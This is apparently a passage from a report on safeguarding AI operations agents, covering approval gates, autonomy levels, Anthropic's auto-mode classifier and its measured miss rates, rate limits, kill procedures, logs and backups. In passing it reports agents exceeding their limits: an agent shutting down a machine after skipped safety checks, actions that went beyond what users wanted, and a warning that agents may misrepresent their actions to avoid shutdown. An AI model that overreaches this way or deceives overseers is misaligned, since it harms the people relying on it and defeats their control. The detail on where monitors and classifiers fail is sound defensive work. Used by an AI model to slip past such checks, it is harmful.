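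A control can also fail safely but leave the agent unable to work. In one of Kenney and colleagues' tests, the product put a key in a request header when the provider expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent got no data. Microsoft has not reported how often its restrictions prevent Azure SRE Agent from resolving an incident.

### Harm through permitted paths

A better sandbox would not have stopped Microsoft's agent from shutting down a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks, because the agent stole nothing and bypassed no network rule. In the code push, the proxy can check the repository and the branch, but not whether the new setting is correct.

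An attacker who controls the agent can also make requests through the proxy without seeing a key. Kenney and colleagues rated several risks from 1 to 25 with and without their product. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt dropped from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions dropped only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's own judgements, not measurements, but the small drop makes sense because a token that can delete records can still do so when a proxy holds it.

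Harm can also occur outside the sandbox after the agent has finished. Suppose an agent has no access to production but can edit a configuration file. If an automated deployment system later applies that file with administrator rights, the agent's edit changes production even though the agent never left its sandbox.

In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, writes that his researchers presented seven cases of coding tools whose sandboxes failed through interactions with trusted software outside the sandbox. He argues that the security boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. His company sells security for AI agents, but NVIDIA's testers also warn against letting an agent write files that other programs will run.

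Ghosh handles this by letting changes leave the sandbox only as a patch, a list of edits to files. Software outside the sandbox decides whether to allow the edits to each file before it writes any of them. Edits to files that control automated builds or the agent's next run need a person's explicit consent. Edits to ordinary source files do not, so a harmful one can still reach production unless a reviewer notices it.

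## Deciding which actions need human approval

An operations agent's request to restart a service may pass every permission check and still be a bad idea. A human reviewer can often catch the mistake, but reviewers are slow and stop paying attention when they have to approve hundreds of requests. The deployer therefore has to decide which actions need human approval.

### Proposing and committing a change

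The usual starting point is to separate drafting a change from applying it. The model may read, gather evidence and draft a change, and a policy gate then decides whether the change takes effect. Help Net Security calls this a propose-commit split and attributes it to a recent survey it doesn't name. The terms and date match the survey by Bilal and colleagues, which describes the design in detail.

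Suppose the inventory agent finds that the application still uses the database's old address, and drafts an edit to the configuration. In Bilal and colleagues' design, the gate allows a change *a* only if

*Π(a) = 1, I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1*

*Π* is the company's policy on access and changes, which might forbid edits during a code freeze. *x ⊕ a* is the state the system would be in after the change. *I* checks that state against invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as the checkout being able to reach the payment service. *E* is the evidence the agent has gathered, and the integrity test checks its source and consistency. If a log line indicates that the database has moved but the database's own metrics show queries arriving normally, the gate refuses the edit.

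If the change also needs a person's approval, the reviewer gets a bundle instead of the agent's chat transcript. The bundle contains the exact change, the conditions that must hold beforehand and the results of the checks. It also includes a plan for trying the change on a small part of the system, the triggers and steps for reversing it, and links to the evidence.

For some changes, the agent should ask the engineer a question before drafting the change. If two network configurations pass every check but would send some traffic along different routes, the engineer's request was ambiguous, and Bilal and colleagues want the agent to ask which one she meant. Approval at the end would be a poor substitute because the reviewer would see only the configuration the agent chose.

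The gate cannot catch harm that no policy or invariant covers, and it can allow a bad change if its information about the system is out of date. None of the studies in the survey tested the full procedure.

### Three approval regimes

The simplest rule is to require human approval for every change. Microsoft was using this rule in production when its engineers described Azure SRE Agent. Reads ran without approval, and deletions were blocked. With this rule, nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous, but the reviewer gets the same kind of request for a disposable test machine as for a payment database.

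A deployer can instead require approval for certain types of command. Microsoft's *tool access policies* page lists separate read and write tools for Azure and Kubernetes commands, and a rule can also match a command's arguments. In a Microsoft demonstration, an agent has to restart a database to clear stale connections. An allowlist lets safe operations through and blocks dangerous commands.

The deployer also has to know which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In Azure SRE Agent, an administrator can write a hook, a small program that runs its own check on a tool call. If the hook returns "allow", it overrides the policy rules, even a rule that denies the action everywhere. Azure logs every override, but a badly written hook could still permit an action the deployer believed it had forbidden.

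A command's name may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that *python3 setup.py* looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. Many of those rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything.

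Under the third regime, a guard assesses the risk of each action in context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, and reported in May that nobody had adopted it in production. The claim about adoption was probably too strong, since Anthropic had described a product of this kind two months earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

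The table compares the regimes for a hypothetical deployer. The deployer's command list allows restarts and Python, requires approval for shutting down virtual machines, and blocks deletions.

| Action | Approve every mutation | Approve by command | Approve by assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one unresponsive copy in staging | Waits | Runs | Runs |
| Restart every copy of the payment service at the busiest hour | Waits | Runs | Waits |
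| Shut down a test machine after five current safety checks | Waits | Waits | Runs |
| Shut down the same machine with two checks missing | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Run a script the agent has just written | Waits | Runs | Waits, unless the guard can establish its effect |
| Delete a database | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Assessing risk gives the most sensible results here, but only if the guard assesses it correctly. The other two regimes don't depend on a guard's judgement.

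### Operation, target and evidence

Microsoft's engineers want their guard to score three inputs, which are the operation, the target and the evidence. A restart is usually a milder operation than a shutdown. The target could be a test machine or something that the whole business depends on. The evidence could be a proven failure, or a check that is missing or that the model made up. A low-risk action goes ahead if the evidence is current, but a person must approve the action if the target is critical or the evidence is weak.

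Approval decisions can also consider the evidence for an action, which permissions and command lists normally ignore. When Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of its five checks, the operation and target matched its instructions. Only the evidence was different, because the logging service had failed. A guard that scored the evidence would have stopped the shutdown, provided the request went through the guard.

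Microsoft called this guard the least settled part of its design and was still building it. In production, every write needed approval and deletions were blocked. But Microsoft says in the same account that the guard already let an alert start an investigation in which the agent took low-risk actions without approval. This seems to conflict with the rule on writes, unless those actions were reads or the guard was running in a trial. Microsoft published no scoring scale, threshold or error rate for the guard.

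Bilal and colleagues propose a formula for scoring changes to a network:

*risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)*

*Blast* estimates the potential impact, *novelty* measures how far the change departs from known safe changes, and *coverage* is the share of what the change touches that the tests exercise. The change can run without further review only if it passes the policy and invariant checks and its risk is below a threshold for the agent's level of autonomy. The deployer chooses the weights α, β and γ and the threshold.

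A simple sum can give a destructive action a lower score than a minor one. Suppose all three weights are 1 and each factor runs from 0 to 1. A familiar, fully tested command that wipes every customer record scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. An untested and unusual change to one server's log format might score 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9. A threshold between these scores would require approval for the log change but not for the wipe. A separate limit on impact avoids this. For cloud services, Bilal and colleagues suggest a fixed cap on the number of users an action may affect.

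### Google's risk checks and autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues base Google's rules on what they call the Safety Trifecta of transparency, real-time risk evaluation and progressive authorisation. For transparency, an agent must log the signals it used, the explanations it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence. The risk evaluation of each proposed action takes into account current deployments, open incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure allowed before the service misses its reliability target. Under progressive authorisation, an agent needs human approval at first and gains autonomy later.

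Google's mandatory dry runs predict what an action would do, which provides part of the information for the risk evaluation. The agent, the safety software and the reviewer can all use the same prediction. For a restart, the reviewer could see that three of ten copies would stop, which is easier to judge than a long command.

An agent at Google can't carry out its own plan and must submit it to a separate control service, Actus, which performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions under way. If the agent has asked to act alone but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the agent's autonomy for that action and sends the request to an engineer.

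Google defines five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | What promotion to this level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | Investigate, decide and act | Nothing |
| L1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests causes | Decide and act | Tools that can do this, and engineers who use them |
| L2, partial | Also carries out changes | Approve each plan | Confidence that the agent proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out |
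| L3, high | Acts alone in specific, well-defined scenarios | Handle new situations, and often receive a notification | High precision and reliability, and robust safety controls |
| L4, full | Manages an entire incident, changing its plan or reversing its actions if necessary | No required role during the incident | The ability to resolve complex incidents in several steps |

The step from L2 to L3 matters most, because nobody approves the change in advance at L3. Google requires "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on past incidents with verified repairs, but publishes no number. Statistical significance is only meaningful relative to a baseline. An agent that is right in 950 of 1,000 incidents does significantly better than 90% but still makes 50 mistakes. Google also doesn't publish the risk score at which Actus calls an engineer, or define the "minor" incidents that its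 AI Operator may handle alone. Another company can copy the order of the levels but has to set its own thresholds.

Google and Microsoft also differ on what human approval is for. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L2 as a fallback when safety checks fail, or as a short stage in which engineers learn to trust the controls. Microsoft's engineers think irreversible, high-consequence actions should require human review, and they don't describe the requirement as temporary.

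### How well people review requests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also accept most of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

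An experiment that Anthropic published in August is stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

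Those testers were working in an artificial environment, with none of their own systems or customers at risk. An engineer reviewing a change to her own payment service would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making automated approval the default. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

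*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). The typical prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A deployer therefore shouldn't let an agent restart services without approval just because engineers have approved restarts 200 times. Google's comparison with verified repairs is a better basis for that decision because it measures whether the agent was right.

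*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to be replacing step-by-step approval with watching, not simply becoming careless. An engineer can watch the agent during a coding session, but not when it responds to an alert while she is asleep.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming. Bilal and colleagues found no long-term study of how engineers supervise an operational agent. They suspect that less experienced operators will miss errors that look plausible, and that any operator's understanding of a system may weaken after the agent has been right for months.

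Better approval prompts may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links an action to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined consequence. For example, sending a file to a supplier may look harmless until the screen shows that the agent put customer records in it ten minutes earlier.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run. Read-only actions and edits to files within the project skip the classifier. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go through it. The classifier's fast first stage allows or blocks each action and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and can overrule it.

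Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Result after the first stage | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Blocked 8.5% of harmless actions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

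The second stage makes the product much less annoying but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to operations agents because it covers well-meaning agents doing too much, as in most of the documented damage to production systems. It is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

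In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Requests during an outage are often just as vague, and one like "get the shop working again" could seem to authorise almost anything.

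The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving an action, and the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it could read everything. This is a reason to be cautious about Google's transparency rule. An agent's logged reasoning may help an engineer investigate a mistake later, but it could also persuade her to approve one. A reviewer can reduce that risk by looking at the change and the evidence before reading the agent's argument for the change.

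In operations, a classifier that can't see tool output can't tell whether the agent got a server's name from a query or invented it, and it can't confirm that a safety check succeeded. It would need access to trusted monitoring data to assess Microsoft's third input, the evidence.

When the system refuses an action, it tells Claude to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. In production, the alternative an agent finds might be worse than the action it first tried, so it may be safer to limit the agent to reads after the first refused write.

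In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the vendor had shown to the testers. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose manual approval may be doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

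Anthropic also hired outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But this is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off.

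Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it said auto mode could be a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Whether people can stay involved in everything

Two US officials disagreed at a conference in October 2026 about when human involvement is necessary (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

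Phogat's position is strongest for irreversible actions. A person may know something that isn't in the logs, such as that a customer's product launch starts in an hour. Having a named approver also makes clear who made the decision. And if a control has a gap, a person reading the request may notice a mistake that the control's designers didn't anticipate.

Rojas's position is strongest when approvals are frequent or the work happens at night. Microsoft's engineers object to approving every meaningful action for much the same reason. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review of AI-written code to become rubber-stamping as the volume of code grows. They would have engineers review designs, intentions and policies instead.

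Microsoft's own figures suggest that approval may be less of a burden than its engineers' objection implies. In March 2026, Microsoft reported more than 1,300 agents on its own services, over 35,000 incidents mitigated and more than 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. Three five-minute approvals per incident would have taken 8,750 hours in total, less than half of one month's savings. The number and length of the approvals are guesses, and Microsoft may set different rules for its internal agents. Even so, an agent that investigates alone and waits for approval before each write can save a lot of work.

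The officials may also disagree less than they appear to, since a person can be responsible for an agent and able to stop it without approving its log queries. It is harder to decide which write operations are important enough for a person to review.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help with that. On average, a review is worth doing if

*probability of an error × loss from the error × reviewer's catch rate > cost of the review*

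In a hypothetical example, an agent's restart request is wrong once in 1,000 times, an error costs $50,000, and a human reviewer catches 60% of errors. Each review then saves an average of 0.001 × $50,000 × 0.6 = $30, so it is worthwhile if it takes $2 of an engineer's time. If an error costs only $500, the review saves an average of $0.30 and wastes $1.70. Review breaks even when an error costs about $3,333.

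The result depends heavily on the catch rate. At the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, the $30 benefit falls to $6.80. At their 5% rate after 50 prompts, it falls to $2.50, barely more than the $2 cost of a review. An unnecessary review can therefore cost more than $2, because it leaves the reviewer with less attention for a later, more important request.

Having a person review the commands a classifier allows may catch few additional errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six, or about 5%. If a classifier stops 89% of errors, reviewing everything it lets through is worth about 0.001 × 0.11 × $50,000 × 0.05 ≈ $0.28 per request. People would be more useful reviewing a short list of severe actions, with time to read each one.

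The cost of a review also includes the wait. If an outage costs $100 a minute and the on-call engineer takes ten minutes to respond, delaying a correct restart for approval adds $1,000 to the cost of the outage, far more than the $30 benefit.

The rule becomes unreliable when errors are rare. If an agent has performed 1,000 restarts without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the benefit of a review could be anywhere between $0 and $90. Agents also seem to make more errors when a tool fails or a credential expires, so an average from quiet weeks underestimates the risk during an outage.

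Severe losses cause a different problem. Suppose an action has a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying every customer record, at a cost of $50 million. With a 60% catch rate, the benefit of reviewing it is $3, so the rule barely justifies a review. But a small company would not survive that loss, and the money it saved on reviews would not make up for it. A probability that small is also impossible to measure, and if it is really one in 100,000, the benefit of review is $300.

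Sometimes the size of the loss is unknown too, as when an agent might expose data or corrupt records without anyone noticing for weeks. The deployer then has no inputs for the formula. For actions that could cause severe, irreversible or unknown losses, the deployer should require approval regardless of the formula's result, or withhold the permission altogether.

The calculation is most useful for frequent, reversible actions whose costs the company knows from experience. The service's owner can approve these in advance, during working hours. For example, she might let the agent restart one copy of the inventory service once if its health check has failed, the dry run lists only that copy, and no other change is under way. When an alert arrives at night, the gate checks these conditions and wakes an engineer if any of them isn't met.

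## Detecting, stopping and undoing harmful actions

Suppose a deployer lets an agent delete old test files from a storage service. Someone changes a naming scheme so that some customers' files look like test files, and the agent starts deleting them. It has the right permissions, and every deletion passes the policy gate. The harm depends on how fast the agent works, how long the deployer takes to stop it, how much each call destroys and how much of that anyone can restore.

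### A bound on the damage

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Many services implement it as a token bucket. Each action uses up a token, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. After a quiet period, an agent can spend the whole bucket at once, which is called a burst. After that, it can act only as fast as new tokens arrive. This gives an upper limit on the damage:

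*damage ≤ (B + r × T) × L*

A rate limit caps the loss at (*B* + *rT*)*L*, where *B* is the burst size, *r* is the permitted rate, *T* is the time from the first harmful action until the last one takes effect, and *L* is the largest loss one action can cause. If the agent may delete two files a minute with no burst, and stopping it takes ten minutes, the deployer loses at most 20 files. Allowing a burst of 30 would raise that to 50.

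The time it takes to stop an agent includes noticing the problem, deciding to act, cutting off the agent's access and waiting for operations the service has already accepted to finish. Noticing the problem can easily take the longest. An agent that deletes two files a minute overnight will have deleted 960 if nobody checks for eight hours.

A cloud provider's own limits are usually far too loose to contain a harmful agent. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a burst of 100 volume deletions and a refill of five per second, so an agent could delete 3,100 volumes in ten minutes. It could shut down 13,000 virtual machines in the same time. AWS sets these limits to keep the service fast and share it fairly among customers, not to protect a customer from its own software.

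AWS also counts separately for each account and region, so an agent that can reach three regions has three allowances. Separate limits for each agent add up in the same way, so ten agents that may each delete two files a minute can delete 200 in ten minutes. It is safer to attach the limit to the storage service and count all deletions together.

The loss from an action can also keep growing after the action has stopped. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in which database errors ended at 2:40 a.m., but connection errors in the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began at 5:30 a.m. and lasted until the afternoon. An estimate of *L* that covered only the database would have left out the load balancer errors.

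### Limiting the size of one action

A limit on the number of actions offers little protection if one action can destroy everything. A limit of one deletion a day would have allowed the single request that deleted PocketOS's production database.

AWS partly deals with large requests by counting machines as well as calls. A request to shut down 1,000 virtual machines uses 1,000 tokens from a second bucket. But a volume of old test logs and a volume of customer records each count as one object, so the deployer has to cap something closer to the actual loss, such as the number of records, the amount of data or the number of customers affected. The file-deleting tool could refuse any call that removes more than 50 files or a whole volume. The rate limit is still necessary, because an agent can split one large deletion into many small ones.

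When an action removes capacity from a running service, the important quantity is how much remains. In 2017, an AWS employee investigating a slow billing system followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one input was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended. AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity (company statement quoted in Axios, 2017).

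Google had similar accidents with ordinary automation. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe an engineer who tried to send one rack of machines to be erased. A bug in a query selected every machine in Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of popular material close to users. Searches slowed down, and the manual clean-up took two days. Google protects itself against such mistakes with a central service that other automation has to ask before it touches a machine. The service uses five kinds of limit:

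| Limit | Google's example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Retire at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers per hour | One action that does too much |
| Concurrency | Have at most 5% of a data centre's delivery machines rebooting at once | Reboots that finish but leave machines broken |
| Sanity check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it | Harm that the condition doesn't mention |
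| Service health | Do not disrupt web search if its on-call engineer was recently paged | A fault that has not set off an alert |
| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading network switches if recent upgrades broke some | The switches that broke first |

Engineers can override these limits, for example to install an urgent security fix, but each override expires automatically. When agents operate the system, the deployer also has to make sure that only people can issue overrides.

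### How Actus carries out a change

Actus, the control service that carries out changes for Google's agents, applies the same approach to a much less predictable caller. Suppose AI Operator classifies a cell (a group of servers in one place) as failing and tries to drain it by sending its traffic elsewhere.

AI Operator first gets a list of tools from Actus, filtered for the situation. The list contains known types of repair, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. Google Cloud describes a similar closed set of standard repairs in its outage walk-through. AI Operator then submits the drain for evaluation, and Actus fills in the missing details to produce an exact plan. After the dry run and its other checks, Actus verifies that enough capacity would remain and that the drain is within a global rate limit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues stress that these last two checks are deterministic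 and apply equally to agents and people.

The capacity check compares the current load with what the remaining cells could handle. Suppose four cells can each handle 100 requests a second and the current load is 280. Draining one leaves capacity for 300, so the drain can go ahead. Draining a second would leave capacity for only 200, so Actus should refuse. Two agents could still cause an outage if both checked at the same moment and each saw four healthy cells, which is a good reason for Actus to look for other actions already under way.

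Once the drain begins, Actus keeps a record of it and repeatedly checks the infrastructure to see whether the drain has succeeded or failed. Engineers can use this record to find and manage it even if AI Operator crashes.

Engineers also have a set of emergency controls that Google calls the "Red Button". They can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke every agent's permission to act without approval. The last option is the mildest because agents can keep investigating and proposing repairs while people approve each change, which may be what engineers want during a large and confusing outage.

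Google has published the design of Actus but no measurements, such as how long the Red Button takes to work or how often Actus has wrongly refused a repair. The design depends on every change going through Actus, so Google's ban on standing credentials for agents matters as much as the Red Button.

### Circuit breakers and staged rollout

A rate limit only slows an agent down, whereas a circuit breaker suspends it when it crosses a threshold. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require a circuit breaker for every agent, mainly to end runaway loops and excessive resource use.

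Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and three AWS specialists. They want the circuit breaker to act without human confirmation because they don't expect an agent to stop and reconsider after a warning, as a person might.

The threshold determines what the breaker can catch. In Google's older automation for setting up clusters of machines, a repair script stopped and notified its user after failing several times. A breaker like that would not help with the lost customer files, because every deletion succeeds. A breaker that suspends the agent after ten deletions in an hour would limit the loss to ten files and any deletions still in progress, even if nobody was watching. It would also interrupt a legitimate clean-up of 11 files, but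 that is a minor drawback.

With a staged rollout, the deployer applies a change to a small part of the system, waits, and continues only if that part stays healthy. Suppose an agent's new configuration goes to one copy of a service, to ten copies ten minutes later, and to all 100 ten minutes after that. Errors that appear within five minutes affect one copy, and errors that take 15 minutes to appear affect ten. If the errors take an hour, the stages don't help because all 100 copies already have the new configuration.

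Longer waits catch more faults, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods to become a bottleneck as AI tools produce more code. They propose faster, automated checks of the live system, including checks on data pipelines to catch bad data before it reaches the next system. Faster checks work well for crashes and error rates but are less likely to find a fault that appears only when monthly invoices go out. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a table, cannot be tried on a small scale first.

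### What the log has to record

After an incident, investigators need to know who asked for the action, what it changed and what evidence the agent had at the time. An entry for a production restart might look like this:

```
time         02:14:07
asked by     alert 8841, under the inventory owner's standing grant
agent        inventory-restarter, run 512, model and prompt versions
action       restart production/inventory, copy 3
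evidence     health check failed at 02:13:40 (stored result 19)
decision     allowed by rule 7; dry run listed copy 3 only
before       software version 4.2, not responding
after        software version 4.2, healthy at 02:15:22
```

The evidence line should point to a stored copy of what the agent read, because the monitoring system may show something different later. If a sub-agent made the call, the entry should also name each agent that passed the task on. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log of exchanges between agents. They also recommend recording memory use and permission changes.

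They would also log the agent's internal reasoning, although the services' own records are better evidence of what the agent did. Google's older administration servers recorded who made each call, its details and its result, so nobody had to rely on the caller's account.

The agent must not be able to change the log. It could erase evidence without meaning to, for example by deleting large old files to free up disk space, or because an attacker asked it to. The six agencies advise deployers to give agents no write access to logs and to hold any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it. In practice, the policy gate and the services write the entries and send them to storage under a separate account. That account should also control how long entries are kept, since an agent that could shorten the period to one day could wipe the log without deleting any entries itself.

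Rittenhouse and Johnson want every prompt, tool call and response kept in storage that nobody can alter. If a prompt contains a customer's password, nobody can remove it. A deployer can reduce this risk by filtering out recognised secrets before writing to the log, restricting who can read the log and setting an expiry date in advance.

Complete logs are also large, and the six agencies warn that agents' long reasoning and repeated context make the important entries hard to find. When an attacker misuses an agent, the agent's log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted identity.

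### The limits of anomaly detection

Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline, a record of what the agent normally does, and raises an alert when the two differ. Baselines for human users don't work for agents. According to Help Net Security, older detection software will flag a coding agent that runs many processes at once, even when nothing is wrong.

Rittenhouse and Johnson advise deployers to start with their riskiest agents and to collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning the detection rules. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running throughout the 30 days. A deployer could restrict them to reading during that month, but the baseline would then contain no writes. Granting a few write permissions under tight fixed limits gives more useful data at a moderate risk.

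A thirty-day baseline may also include no serious outages. During an outage, an operations agent should behave unusually, reading unfamiliar logs and restarting services it rarely touches, so the detector is likely to raise false alarms just when engineers are busiest. A new model version can also change how the agent behaves and make part of the baseline obsolete. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post by Rittenhouse, recommends baselines that adapt as agents change. This reduces false alarms, but the baseline could gradually come to include harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed.

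Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month and ten are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If every alert tripped a circuit breaker, the agent would stop more than 30 times a day. Fixed limits are therefore a better trigger for automatic suspension, and anomaly alerts are better for choosing what an engineer should review.

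Some warning signs can be detected without a baseline of normal behavior. The SANS Institute recommends honey tokens, which are fake credentials placed where an attacker would look for real ones. No legitimate task uses them, so any attempt to use one should trigger an alert. They could also expose an agent that searches files for another key to finish its task after its own login fails, but only if it tries the fake key before it finds a real one.

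Detection also takes time. Rittenhouse and Johnson measure how long a weakness stays open to attack in "attack surface minutes", but an agent can act in milliseconds, so the alert for a single destructive call arrives after the damage is done.

### Stopping an agent

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend containing an agent on several layers at once, because any one of them may fail or take effect slowly. A complete stop also has to cover work that the agent has already handed to something else:

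1. **Revoke its credentials.** This includes any right to obtain new ones. Some services accept a short-lived token until it expires, even after the deployer has revoked it, and that delay counts towards *T*.
2. **Suspend its sessions.** Switch off the alerts and schedules that start it as well, or the next alert will launch a new run.
3. **Block egress.** This prevents the sandbox from sending out data or contacting a service with a key that nobody knew it had.
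4. **Disable its tools.** The policy gate should refuse every call from the agent. Keep the sandbox and its memory for the investigation.
5. **Deal with operations in flight.** List everything that services have accepted but not finished, and decide whether to cancel each item or let it complete. Include queued deployments, which may run later under a different identity.
6. **Find its sub-agents.** Use the log to trace every agent that received a task or credential from it, and stop those too.

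An on-call engineer should be able to run the first four steps at night with a single command. Rittenhouse and Johnson also restrict the agent's access to data and increase logging at this point. The command needs its own credentials and has to work when the agent's platform is down.

Engineers should confirm that an agent has stopped by checking the services' records for new calls under its identity or those of its sub-agents. The agent's own statement is not enough. The six agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

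### When an abrupt stop does harm

Some operations are more dangerous if they stop halfway than if they finish or never start. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's traffic from one data centre to another and has closed the old route but not yet opened the new one. If an engineer revokes its credentials then, the shop stays offline. Stopping a database migration halfway could leave some records in the old format and some in the new, with no version of the application able to read both.

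Running the procedure again doesn't always help. Google's cluster scripts were supposed to be idempotent, meaning that running one twice had the same effect as running it once. Some weren't, and a repair triggered by an unreliable test could leave a system inconsistent.

A deployer can reduce this risk by having a control service, instead of the agent, carry out multi-step operations. The service can then finish or reverse the current step after the agent loses access. In the traffic example, the service would open the new route before closing the old one, so that a stop at any point leaves at least one route open.

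The right kind of stop also depends on what is going wrong. If the agent is deleting records or sending data out, every second adds to the loss, so an immediate stop is almost always better. If it is making slow, questionable configuration changes, an engineer can block new actions and let the current one finish. AWS's post similarly separates behaviour that software should contain immediately from behaviour that needs human judgement. The deployer should choose the kind of stop for each type of operation in advance, because an engineer may not know during an incident what a half-finished migration looks like.

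Stopping an agent also leaves the original outage unresolved. When AI Operator cannot find a cause, it posts its whole investigation to Google's incident page so that an engineer can continue from there. Engineers who have stopped a misbehaving agent could use a similar record, but they should recheck the agent's findings before acting on them.

### Restoring what the agent changed

Deletions are easiest to undo when the service uses delayed deletion, which hides an object immediately but keeps its data for a set period. The delay must be longer than the deployer might take to notice the deletion. With a 48-hour window like Railway's, a volume that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on Friday is gone before staff return at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. The agent must also lack permission to shorten the delay or purge deleted objects.

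Delayed deletion doesn't help when an agent overwrites data with wrong values, so the deployer needs backups from several points in time. A backup made after the error will contain the error too. If the service makes a backup every six hours, a restore can lose up to six hours of newer records.

Rittenhouse and Johnson advise keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. This protects the backups from an agent using its normal access, but not from one that has found an administrator's key. Write-once storage protects them in both cases. *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day*, from the data company Snowflake, describes the company's version, in which even an account administrator cannot change or delete a backup. The deployer also needs to have restored a backup recently, because only a test restore shows whether the backup works and how long recovery takes.

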